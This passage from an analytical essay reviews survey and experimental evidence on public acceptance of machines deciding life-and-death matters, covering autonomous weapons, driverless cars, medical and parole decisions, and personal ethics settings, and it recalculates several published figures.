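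Michael Horowitz raised a more serious problem in Duck of Minerva's *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), which is that someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, for reasons unrelated to autonomy. In his own experiment, opposition weakened considerably when the autonomous weapon was more useful than the alternatives. Carpenter had criticised that experiment in Duck of Minerva's *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016). Their dispute is partly about what a poll should measure. Horowitz wanted to know how opinion would respond to the arguments people hear in a real debate, while Carpenter preferred to let people explain their views without prompting.

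Ipsos later ran several international polls for Human Rights Watch, in which about 61% of respondents opposed the weapons. Its 2020 poll also asked opponents for their reasons, and Rosendorf and colleagues report these figures:

| Reason | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| The weapons would "cross a moral line" | 66% |
| They would be unaccountable | 53% |
| They would be subject to technical malfunctions | 42% |

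The shares add up to 161%, so many people must have given more than one reason. If 61% of respondents were opponents, about 40% of everyone polled (0.61 × 0.66) thought the weapons would cross a moral line. That line could be killing without human judgement or killing too many civilians, so the 40% may include people of both the moral types that Horowitz and Maxey describe.

Other surveys conflict on how firm the opposition is. *Adopting AI* (2023) found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to support every autonomous use in the study except weapons, and that opposition to military uses rose slightly between 2018 and 2020. If the objection came only from unfamiliarity, people who knew more about the technology should have objected less to the weapons. But Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which Americans opposed developing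 AI-enabled weapons by 48% to 39%, then changed their views when asked to suppose that another country was developing them. A principled opponent would have no reason to switch, since a rival's weapon doesn't make one's own any better able to understand what it means to kill someone. But "AI-enabled" also includes weapons that a human controls, so the switch may have come mostly from people who never objected to autonomy.

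### Nine countries, and a principle that predicts little

The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues measured principled opposition directly. Respondents rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable.

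The appendix gives each country's average for the first statement but not the share who agreed. The average does set a minimum for that share. If a share *s* of respondents chose 5, 6 or 7, the average would be highest if all of them chose 7 and everyone else chose 4. So

average ≤ 7*s* + 4(1 − *s*), which means *s* ≥ (average − 4) / 3

In Germany, where the average was 6.17, at least 72% of respondents (2.17 / 3) must have agreed. The true share is almost certainly higher, because some people will have chosen 5 or 6 and others will have disagreed. The last column of the table gives the average rating, also from 1 to 7, of how appropriate people found fully autonomous lethal force.

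| Country | "Machines should never…" (average) | Minimum share agreeing | Autonomous lethal force (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.17 | 72% | 4.15 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 71% | 4.65 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 71% | 3.89 |
| France | 6.12 | 71% | 4.42 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 71% | 4.22 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 70% | 4.87 |
| United States | 6.05 | 68% | 4.31 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 57% | 5.06 |
| China | 5.49 | 50% | 4.98 |

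Jungherr and colleagues write that every use had average support above the scale's midpoint in every country, and give the midpoint as 3.5. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. Against the correct figure, 53 of the 54 averages are above the midpoint and one is below it, the British rating of 3.89 for autonomous lethal force. (They also single out that rating as below the midpoint, which is true only if the midpoint is 4.) With 767 answers and a standard deviation of 1.94, its margin of error is

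1.96 × 1.94 / √767 ≈ 0.14

so British opinion may be evenly balanced.

These ratings are surprisingly mild for people who so strongly agree that machines should never make such decisions. The description is probably part of the reason. Respondents rated an AI-controlled "defence system" that destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. Defending one's own troops sounds more acceptable than hunting people down, and "units" might be empty vehicles. Jungherr and colleagues expect principled opposition to matter more for an offensive weapon.

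Some opponents may also be missing from the averages. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six military uses, compared with 6.6% in China. People with stronger principled opposition were more likely to leave all six unrated. Jungherr and colleagues infer that these respondents had not yet formed firm views. But someone who rejects military AI outright might also decline to rate how "appropriate" it is.

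Across the six uses together, each extra point of principled opposition was associated with a change of −0.01 in support, which can't be distinguished from zero. In a follow-up analysis that Jungherr and colleagues had not planned in advance, support for autonomous lethal force was 0.17 points lower for each standard deviation increase in principled opposition. People with stronger principled opposition also showed slightly lower support for lethal uses as a group and slightly higher support for non-lethal ones. People who object to machines deciding to kill don't seem to extend the objection to non-lethal uses, such as software that reads satellite images.

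Even for autonomous lethal force, the link is weak. In raw terms, each point of principled opposition lowered the rating by 0.13. Two people who differed as much as possible in their principled opposition, but were otherwise alike, would therefore differ by only

6 × 0.13 ≈ 0.8 points

on the seven-point scale. The same calculation for how beneficial people think AI is to society gives 6 × 0.53 ≈ 3.2 points. If everyone who strongly agreed with the three statements rejected autonomous killing whatever the results, principled opposition should make far more difference than that.

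The wording of the statements may explain some of this. None of them includes the words "even if fewer people would die". A respondent can agree that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable because she expects them to kill civilians, and so score highly for principled opposition even though her objection depends on the outcome. It is also easy to agree that machines should "never" decide when the statement includes no enemy and nobody to protect.

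### Choosing between two drones

Rosendorf and colleagues ran a survey in which sticking to the principle had a downside. In June 2022, they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against the militant group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village, and participants chose whether he should use a drone whose human pilot picked the target or one whose software did. Because both options were drone strikes, someone who just disliked weapons had no reason to prefer the pilot. This addresses Horowitz's complaint about ordinary polls.

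When the description didn't compare the drones' accuracy, only 7% chose the autonomous one. Other groups read that the two were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, or that the piloted drone was somewhat or much more likely to do so. The results are in odds ratios, where the odds are the share choosing the autonomous drone divided by the share choosing the piloted one. In the first group, these were 0.07 / 0.93 ≈ 0.075. Telling people that the risks were equal multiplied the odds by 2.011:

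0.075 × 2.011 ≈ 0.15, or a share of 0.15 / 1.15 ≈ 13%

The remaining shares in the table follow in the same way and are approximate, because the 7% is rounded.

| What participants read about the risk to civilians | Odds ratio to the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison | – | 7% |
| Equal risk | 2.011 | about 13% |
| Piloted drone somewhat riskier | 10.24 | about 61% |
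| Piloted drone much riskier | 1.241 (not significant) | about 66% |

Most people in the first group seem to have assumed that software would make more mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 Americans put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But fear of error can't be the whole objection, because those who thought the risks were roughly equal still tended to choose the pilot, as did the great majority in the experiment's equal-risk group.

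Neither dignity nor responsibility clearly accounts for the rest. One group in the main experiment read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. They were no more willing to choose the autonomous drone than people who read only about the equal risks. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to establish legal accountability for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief didn't predict which drone respondents chose. Participants in the main experiment rarely mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice in their own words. More than half of the opponents in the Ipsos poll did agree that the weapons would be unaccountable, which suggests that people recognise the problem when asked about it but seldom raise it themselves.

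There was slightly more support for the dignity argument. A month after the experiment, 836 of the participants rated how much they agreed that even terrorists deserve dignity, that only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and that an automated method of execution would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. People who agreed more strongly were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But agreeing that only humans should be allowed to kill humans is close to restating a preference for the human-operated drone, so some of this link is built into the questions. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference between the drones in terms of human dignity, although 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. Some people, including one who wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", evidently feel that it is wrong for a machine to kill but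 don't explain this in terms of dignity, as Asaro and Heyns do.

A later experiment, *Mind over Metal* by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, suggests that the effect of risk isn't limited to Americans. It surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than elsewhere, as it was for most uses in the nine-country survey.

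In the American experiment, about a third of participants still chose the piloted drone after reading that it was much more likely to kill civilians. That third should include anyone who opposed autonomous killing whatever the results, along with people who didn't believe the figures. Those who chose the autonomous drone may also have thought there was something wrong with letting software pick the target, but if so, they thought killing more civilians was worse.

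## The case for letting machines decide, and whether better results change minds

The participants who chose the autonomous drone once it was less likely to kill civilians were acting on the main argument for letting machines decide. When someone or something has to make a fatal choice, and a machine's choices would leave fewer people dead, insisting on a human means that some people die who would have lived. Others may feel uneasy about a machine deciding, but on this argument their unease can't justify rejecting the machine, because it is a much smaller harm than death.

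Kidney exchange shows how a machine's choices could save lives. Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, describe how patients whose willing donors are a poor match can swap donors. Suppose a hospital has four pairs of patients and donors. Pair 1 can swap with pair 2, pair 2 with pair 3, and pair 3 with pair 4. If a coordinator matches pairs 2 and 3 first, pairs 1 and 4 have nobody to swap with, and only two patients get kidneys. Matching 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gets kidneys for all four. A person can easily find the better plan for four pairs, but with several hundred pairs a person will miss combinations that a program finds. If a hospital insists on a human coordinator anyway, patients who could have received kidneys may die waiting.

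Nobody loses from the better plan, because pairs 2 and 3 get kidneys either way. Driverless cars are a harder case because, even if they kill far fewer people than human drivers do, they will kill some people whom a human driver would have missed. Supporters can reply that human drivers kill even more people whom the car would have missed. Before anyone knows which group they will be in, everybody has a better chance of surviving with the safer cars, provided the risk falls for people outside the cars as well as inside them.

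Unease should also matter to someone who cares only about how many lives are saved. If patients avoid a hospital because a program ranks them there, or people keep driving because they don't trust the car, the machine will save fewer lives than we would expect from its record.

### The safety record of driverless cars

Waymo reports that its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes they were in, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The reductions in the table are Waymo's figures, and the other numbers are calculated from them.

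| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | about 58 | about 3 | 55 (95%) |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | about 435 | about 78 | 357 (82%) |

Three crashes is a small number, so luck could have affected the 95% reduction. Assuming the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval around three crashes runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%, a very large improvement even at the low end.

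The estimate has been fairly stable. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes a figure of 94% for the 220 million miles up to March 2026. A peer-reviewed paper, which Waymo summarises, covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. It found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists, so the benefit extends to people outside the car. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the paper's figure for suspected serious injuries as 85%.

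Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, although CleanTechnica reports that it shares its data so outsiders can evaluate them. The average human driver is also easier to beat than a careful one, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. The main figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show how many lives the cars have saved. Waymo estimated that its cars, driving over 4 million miles a week, were preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days.

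More importantly for the argument, these are crashes the cars avoided, not dilemmas they resolved well. A car that detects a child early enough to stop never has to choose between the child and its passenger. The figures don't show what a Waymo would do in the tunnel, or whether people would approve.

Supporters can still use the figures, because any car that avoids those crashes will also do something in the tunnel. Suppose that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region and driverless cars would kill 200, five of them in dilemmas. Even if the cars chose the wrong victim all five times, a ban would prevent five bad choices but lead to 800 more deaths a year. This is a strong argument for allowing the cars, but it doesn't support any particular crash rule, because the 800 people survive whatever the car does in the tunnel.

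The figures don't apply to weapons or patient ranking, where the machine's only purpose is to choose between people. Its supporters would need evidence about those choices.

### Approval when the outcome is known

Bigman and Gray tested whether better results would make people accept a machine's decision. In their first study, on driving, participants rated it much more permissible for a human to decide than for a program. But they did not know how well either would drive, and some may have rated the program lower because they expected it to kill more people.

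In Study 2, on parole decisions, a state committee scored 3.42 and a supercomputer called CompNet scored 1.80. The comparison somewhat favored the committee, because participants read that parole depends partly on a convict's remorse and victims' emotional testimony, and that the committee included experts and community representatives.

In Studies 3 to 6, participants learned how the decision turned out. In Study 3, a car has hit a boy called Jason and damaged his spine. Surgery could prevent permanent paralysis but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or a computer called HealthComp decides to operate, and Jason dies. Study 4 used the drone strike in which four children die. Study 5 added a version in which the missile kills the terrorist and causes only minor injuries to a few bystanders. In Study 6, Jason's operation succeeds and he regains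 control of his body.

| Study | Decision | Outcome | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driving | Not given | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| 2 | Parole | Not given | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| 3 | Surgery | Jason dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Drone strike | Four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| 5 | Drone strike | Good for half of participants, bad for half | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
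| 6 | Surgery | Jason recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |

Study 5 gives the clearest measure of how much the outcome matters, because it varied the outcome and the decider separately. A good outcome raised the average rating by 0.71 points, from 2.37 to 3.08, while having a human decide raised it by 1.63. The gap between the colonel and the computer was not reliably different when the strike went well. Good results improved people's opinion of both deciders, but they still rated the computer lower.

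Bigman and Gray conclude that people don't object only because they expect machines to produce worse outcomes. That goes a little too far, because one success says little about the next case. Suppose someone thinks HealthComp is equally likely to be a system whose decisions turn out well 75% of the time or one with a 95% record. After Jason recovers, the probability that it is the better system rises only to

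0.95 / (0.95 + 0.75) ≈ 56%

A participant could be glad that Jason recovered and still expect more patients to die under HealthComp than under Dr. Jones. To test whether results change people's minds, researchers have to show them a track record, as Study 9 did.

### How much the machine's lack of a mind explains

Bigman and Gray attribute the objection to mind perception. People think a moral decision requires the ability to think and to feel, and they see less of both in a machine. In Study 3, participants rated Dr. Jones's agency at 4.10 and HealthComp's at 2.31. They rated Dr. Jones's experience at 3.96 and HealthComp's at 1.12, so they saw the computer as limited in its ability to think and almost unable to feel.

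The table shows how the mediation analyses divide the gap between human and machine in Studies 3 to 6. Its coefficients are twice the published ones, which measure half that gap.

| Study | Gap | Through agency | Through experience | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (surgery, Jason dies) | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.74 | −0.32 |
| 4 (drone strike) | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 5 (drone strike, both outcomes) | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
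| 6 (surgery, Jason recovers) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.36 | −0.30 |

A negative remainder means people would slightly prefer the machine if they saw as much mind in it as in the doctor, but neither negative figure is distinguishable from zero. In Study 6, the part explained by perceived experience is also indistinguishable from zero. When Jason recovers, people seem to doubt mainly whether the computer can think.

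The wording of the studies may have affected these figures. In Studies 3 to 5, participants read that the computer was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", while the doctor or colonel had a great capacity for it, which would have drawn their attention to compassion. Bigman and Gray therefore repeated Study 4 without those descriptions. The gap shrank only from 1.28 to 1.12, and experience still accounted for about half of it, so the wording didn't create the effect.

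A more serious limit is that cause and effect may be reversed. People may say that a computer can't think because they dislike the idea of it ordering a missile strike. There is a sign of this in Study 5, where participants saw more mind in the decider when the strike succeeded (2.89 on average) than when it failed (2.56), though the outcome doesn't change a computer's or a colonel's capacity to feel fear. If approval of the outcome can affect ratings of mind, so can disapproval of the machine.

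Showing that a decider's mind matters requires varying it directly, which Bigman and Gray did with a human. They gave 485 people a similar drone story and described Colonel Jones as having high or low agency (the ability to think) and high or low experience (the ability to feel). His permissibility rating was 3.27 with high agency and 2.71 with low agency, and 3.24 with high experience and 2.76 with low experience. This is good evidence that people want a decider who thinks and feels, at least when the decider is a person. But each difference is only about half a point, and the computer was rated more than a point below the colonel in every drone study.

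The researchers also tried to make a machine seem to have more of a mind. In Study 8, 240 people listened to HealthComp introduce itself, either in a flat computer voice that said it had no emotions or in an expressive voice that said it had them. The expressive voice raised its experience rating from 1.14 to 1.95. Permissibility rose from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be chance. Further analysis suggested that seeing more mind in the computer made people more accepting of its decisions, but that something else about the expressive voice made them less accepting by a similar amount. Bigman and Gray suspect that machines unnerve people when they seem to have feelings.

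This was a weak test of whether feeling matters, because a recorded claim to have emotions wasn't enough to persuade people that HealthComp could feel. Even with the expressive voice, it scored less than 2 for experience, whereas Dr. Jones scored about 4 in the other surgery studies. A machine that people believed could feel might fare better.

### When people compare track records

In Study 9, about 200 participants saw success rates for Dr. Jones and a computer, HealthComp, and chose which should decide about Jason's surgery. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the computer. That share was 72% when the computer had a 95% success rate and the doctor still had 75%.

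The two groups were different people, but random assignment should have made them similar, so comparing their answers gives an estimate of how much better a machine has to be. About 7% would accept the computer with no advantage. Another 65% favored the doctor but would switch if the computer's success rate were higher by some amount up to 20 percentage points. The remaining 28% preferred the doctor even though his decisions would turn out badly in 20 more cases out of every 100. Some of them may be opposed on principle and others may not have believed the figures, as with the third of Americans who kept the human-operated drone when it was much more dangerous to civilians.

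Another version of the study seems to show the opposite. In it, 409 people each read about only one decider, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%, and rated how permissible it was for that decider to decide. The success rate made no significant difference. HealthComp averaged 2.49 and Dr. Jones 2.94. Even with a 95% success rate, the computer averaged 2.63, slightly below the doctor with a 75% rate, although that difference could be chance.

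The doctor's average rating also stayed at about 2.94 whether he succeeded 75% or 95% of the time, so the computer's flat ratings don't show that people ignore its record because it's a computer. Hardly anyone would say that a surgeon's record doesn't matter, so people probably struggle to judge a success rate by itself. All participants read that doctors average 75%, but nothing made them choose between the two.

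Both ways of asking are realistic. A hospital board deciding whether to buy HealthComp would compare its record with that of the doctors. A mother who learns that a computer decided on her son's operation would judge that computer alone, and may not think of its better record. A government could therefore have majority support for a machine when it presents the comparison, but face outrage after a particular death.

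In three surveys of about 100 people each, Kramer and colleagues asked whether humans or computers should make 18 kinds of decision, from criminal sentencing to choosing which advertisements consumers see. People who had heard more about computers making a certain kind of decision were generally more willing to let them make it. Neither age nor any of the personality measures tested consistently predicted people's answers.

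To see whether familiarity causes acceptance, the researchers asked 177 people about kidney exchange before and after they read an article on it. Opinion moved about half a point towards computers on a five-point scale. But opinion about investigating bribery, which the article did not mention, also moved by about 0.2 points, so part of the change may come from asking people twice. Some versions of the article said that computers achieve higher success rates, and others said that computers already coordinate some exchanges. Each version had only about 44 readers, too few to tell reliably which statement changed opinion more.

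A further experiment with 154 people gave clearer results. Each person considered several hypothetical statements from a trusted authority. Hearing that computers had higher success rates moved opinion more than hearing that they were already in use, and hearing both moved it most. Hearing only that computers were in use moved opinion 0.78 points towards computers. When the statement added that there wasn't yet enough data to say whether computers did better, opinion moved 0.29 points towards humans instead. People seem to assume that a machine already in use works, unless they're told there isn't enough data to know.

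### Keeping the machine as an adviser

In Study 7, Bigman and Gray let 100 people choose who should decide about Jason's surgery. Ninety-six chose the doctor, but 64 of them wanted him to have the computer's advice. An advisory role looks like an easy compromise, because the hospital would benefit from the computer's calculations and a human would still make the decision.

Kramer and colleagues found less support for a similar arrangement. They told some participants that humans could override the computers' decisions and others that they could not. This made no significant difference in any of the three surveys. People may not see an override as human control, because a human who can override a computer may never do anything, whereas a doctor who asks a computer for advice still has to make a decision. Each participant also saw only one version. As with the success rates, participants might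 have cared more if they had been able to choose between a system with an override and one without.

The compromise fares even worse when the decision is to end life support. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 people. Most of the experiments used a story set in 2051 about Andy, who has been in a coma for five years since a traffic accident and will probably never wake. Participants rated their moral approval of the decision about his life support on a seven-point scale.

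In two of the experiments, one in Finnish and one in English, one party recommended switching off the life support and another decided to do it. The two were an AI and a robot doctor, an AI and a human doctor, or two humans. Approval was highest when both were human. It averaged 0.57 points higher than in the other two arrangements among 285 Finnish speakers, and 0.77 points higher among 401 English speakers. Approval was lower when an AI made the recommendation, even if a human made the final decision.

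A human with an AI adviser may not be fully in charge either. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) found that an AI's behaviour affected the moral decisions of people who interacted with it, and that they reported feeling less responsible for those decisions. If doctors mostly follow the computer and feel less answerable for what happens, patients get much of what they objected to. But a doctor who always ignores the computer will lose patients its advice could have saved. The compromise works only if doctors notice when the computer is wrong and follow it otherwise, and none of these experiments tested whether they can.

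### Ending life support

Laakasuo and colleagues' first two experiments compared a human doctor with a robot doctor. When the doctor switched Andy's life support off, approval was higher for the human than for the robot, by 0.76 points among English speakers and 0.52 points among Czech speakers. When the doctor kept it on, approval did not reliably differ.

This is a problem for the mind perception explanation. If people objected to the robot because it can't think or feel, they should have objected whichever decision it made. Laakasuo and colleagues treat the two effects as separate, because they asked whether the decision was right, while Bigman and Gray asked whether the decider should be the one to make it. Someone could believe that a robot should not have made the decision and still be relieved that it kept Andy alive.

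The researchers also suggest that people object because some mistakes can't be corrected. If a doctor keeps life support on for someone who will never wake, another doctor can switch it off later, but nobody can undo the mistake of switching it off for someone who would have woken. Anyone who trusts a robot's prognosis less than a human's should therefore want the robot to keep life support on when in doubt, and would object mainly when it switches life support off. On this account, the objection depends on outcomes and should weaken if people believe the robot is competent.

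An experiment with 1,089 people tested this by describing the doctor either as precise and praised by colleagues or as constantly making mistakes. When both the human and the robot were competent, the human's lead in approval for switching off life support was only 0.15 points, which could be chance. But a new gap appeared for keeping it on, where the human led by 0.47 points. The playing-safe explanation did not predict this. Perhaps people thought a competent robot should know that Andy would not wake and so had no excuse for keeping him alive.

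Accuracy by itself made little difference. In another experiment, 1,097 people read about an AI that switched off life support. Its past predictions had been between 77% and 97% correct, which everyone was told was much better than a senior doctor could achieve. Approval rose by 0.02 points on the seven-point scale for each extra percentage point of accuracy, a difference of about 0.4 points between the least and most accurate AI.

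That change is small given what is at stake. If the accuracy figure applies equally to patients like Andy, an AI that is 77% accurate and switches off life support for 100 of them would end the lives of about 23 who might have woken, compared with about 3 for an AI that is 97% accurate. Each participant saw only one figure, so this may be another case of people finding it hard to judge a number without something to compare it with. The AI's ability to explain its decision added 0.21 points, and the researchers calculate that an AI without that ability would need an extra 12 percentage points of accuracy to make up the difference.

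A patient's own wishes might matter more. In one experiment with 830 people, a dying patient, conscious but struggling to breathe, repeatedly asked the doctor to end the suffering. When the doctor removed the respirator, the human doctor's lead over the robot was only 0.29 points, which could have been chance. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that respect for the patient's choice may remove the objection to the robot, which would fit the claim of self-determination.

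The evidence for this is weak. The interval around the 0.29 points runs from −0.11 to 0.70, so the gap could be nearly as large as it was for the unconscious Andy. Participants also clearly favored the human doctor in three other cases where the patient had asked for help. In these, the doctor never started the treatment, gave risky pain relief that proved fatal, or sedated the patient so that he died. The researchers dropped one of their six approval questions after it gave odd results, and they describe all eight experiments as exploratory because none of their hypotheses held consistently. Laakasuo says in the University of Turku's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by* that it is "still a scientific mystery" when people judge machines more harshly.

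### Applying a rule that humans have made

People may be more willing to accept a machine if it makes no moral decision of its own. In the first four studies of *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, people responded better to a company that had an AI check its compliance with existing moral rules than to one that had a human do it. Among 299 people who read about a bank, the average rating was 5.24 out of 7 with the AI and 4.21 with the human.

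To test whether this is because people suspect humans of bending the rules for profit, the researchers told some participants that the human or the AI had previously put financial gain ahead of ethics. If people preferred the AI because they thought it had no such motive, this should have reduced the AI's advantage. The advantage was almost the same, at 0.30 points compared with 0.32 for participants who read nothing about past behaviour. The test didn't confirm the explanation, but it didn't rule it out either, because people still suspected the human more than the AI.

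The fifth study compared applying rules with making them. Its 302 American participants rated whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes at a clothing company, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9 in the group told that the job was to apply existing labour standards, and 34.5 in the group told that it was to decide what the standards should be. More than half of the second group cited the emotion, subjectivity or complexity of moral decisions, compared with a third of the first.

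People were more open to an AI that applied rules than to one that made them, but in this direct comparison they didn't prefer it to a human. The 46.9 has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is indistinguishable from an even split. Opinions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 points.

The finding may not extend to cars, because nobody dies in these studies and a company's labour standards are much easier to write down than the right response to every possible crash. If it does, it suggests that people would object less to a program that carried out a crash rule written by a legislature than to one that worked out for itself whom to hit. Both programs might make the car do the same thing in the tunnel, but with the first, the legislature would have decided whether the child or the passenger should die.

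## Whether personal choice can be squared with everyone's safety

If a legislature set a rule for how self-driving cars should act in a crash, people would still have to be willing to ride in cars that follow it. One obvious rule is to minimise deaths, but a car following it would sometimes kill its own passenger to save others. A personal ethics setting would let passengers refuse this, but it would put people outside the car at greater risk. Surveys suggest that most people admire cars that minimise deaths but would prefer that other people buy them.

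### Approving of a car and wanting to own it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Science* in 2016, reports six online surveys, up from three in the 2015 draft. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed 1,928 Americans between June and November 2015 through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 25 cents each.

In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated the most moral way to program cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. Their median prediction of how cars would really behave was 70, so they expected cars to protect the passenger more than they thought was moral.

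In the second survey, only 23% of 451 people approved of killing the passenger to save one pedestrian, which is the choice in the tunnel. Approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved, reaching a level similar to the first survey's 76%.

The third survey asked 259 people to imagine sitting in the car, in some cases with a family member. They still rated sacrificing the passengers as moral on average, between 54 and 66 out of 100. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians.

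In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several kinds of car three times, based on how moral each was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars working that way, and how likely they were to buy it. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others, but 33 as a car to buy. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but each person is tempted to leave the cooperating to others.

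Governments often solve such problems with a law, as when they require vaccinations before children start school. Participants disliked that solution here. When 376 people rated whether the law should enforce the sacrifice, the average was below 50 out of 100 in every scenario. The highest averages, between 33 and 46, were for cases where a car's software could save ten lives. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of considering a driverless car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

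The figures don't show that 38% of buyers would refuse to buy one, because they are ratings of an imaginary purchase by people who could not have bought a driverless car in 2015. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap reflects opinion when the issue was very new to the public and may not last. Still, *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* also found a significant difference between how people would design such a car and which one they would buy. It suggests that buying a car that may kill you provokes an emotional reaction, much as pushing a man off a footbridge does, while designing one prompts calmer reasoning.

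### Seeing the crash from the pavement

In their commentary on *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) argue that the surveys created the conflict by giving participants incomplete information. Some scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves in the car, but never on the road in front of it. A buyer may not have realised that she will also be a pedestrian, and that other people's self-protective cars will then endanger her. Martin and colleagues expect that people with full information would favour saving the most lives even as buyers. Their commentary proposes an experiment to test this but reports no results.

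Fuller information might well change how people vote, but it gives a self-interested buyer much less reason to change which car she buys, because her own car's setting doesn't protect her when she is walking. She is safest if everyone else buys the self-sacrificing car and she doesn't.

Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, asked 1,390 participants across four experiments in Germany to imagine themselves as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Participants had 15 seconds to say whether a car should hit an obstacle and kill its passengers or carry on and kill the pedestrians. Two experiments had one passenger and up to ten pedestrians, and the other two had one pedestrian and up to ten passengers.

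People favoured their own side in every experiment. But most people who imagined being the passenger still wanted the car to sacrifice them once it could save several pedestrians. In the first experiment with several passengers, people who imagined being the lone pedestrian also came to accept being sacrificed to save the passengers. So self-interest changes the point at which people accept a sacrifice, but they can still accept one.

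Participants might simply have been embarrassed to look selfish. Mayer and colleagues checked this in a fifth experiment with an indirect method of questioning that hides each person's answer. One such method, the crosswise model, pairs a sensitive statement, such as "the car should sacrifice me to save ten pedestrians", with a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December". Participants say only whether they agree with exactly one of the two, or with both or neither. If a share *π* agrees with the sensitive statement and a known share *p* with the harmless one, the share answering "both or neither" is

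*λ* = *πp* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *p*), so *π* = (*λ* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

About one person in six is born in those two months. If 40% answered "both or neither" (an invented figure), then *π* = (0.40 + 0.167 − 1) / (0.333 − 1) = 0.65, so 65% would accept the sacrifice, though nobody could tell which respondents they were. Mayer and colleagues found no sign that embarrassment had led people to say they would sacrifice themselves.

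People also sacrificed themselves in a driving simulator. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, put 189 people in a virtual car on a mountain road, where they had four seconds to choose between hitting a group of people and driving towards a chasm. They chose the chasm in 52% of cases when the group had two people, 57% with three, 63% with four and roughly 70% with five or more. Of the participants, 39% always sacrificed themselves, 20% never did, 17% switched from saving themselves to saving the group as it grew, and the rest followed no clear pattern.

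No participant was in danger, and most were young students, so real drivers may be less willing to sacrifice themselves. Even if real drivers would act the same way, these results don't contradict the buying surveys. Someone can be ready to die for five strangers she sees in the road and still not want to commit to that when buying a car, particularly if her children will ride in it.

### A game in which everyone ends up less safe

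Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that a personal ethics setting would be bad even for the people who want one. Bracanović summarises their case in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*. They treat the choice of setting as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all do worse when everyone is selfish than when nobody is.

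In a simplified example with invented figures, one million people live in a region where, in 1,000 crashes a year, a car can save either its one occupant or two people outside it. Everyone is equally likely to be in any of the three positions. Each person therefore has a 0.1% chance each year of being the occupant in such a crash and a 0.2% chance of being one of the people outside.

If every car minimises deaths, it kills the occupant each time, so 1,000 people die a year and each person's risk is 0.1%. If every car protects its occupant, 2,000 people die and the risk is 0.2%. Now suppose Johanna sets her car differently from everyone else's.

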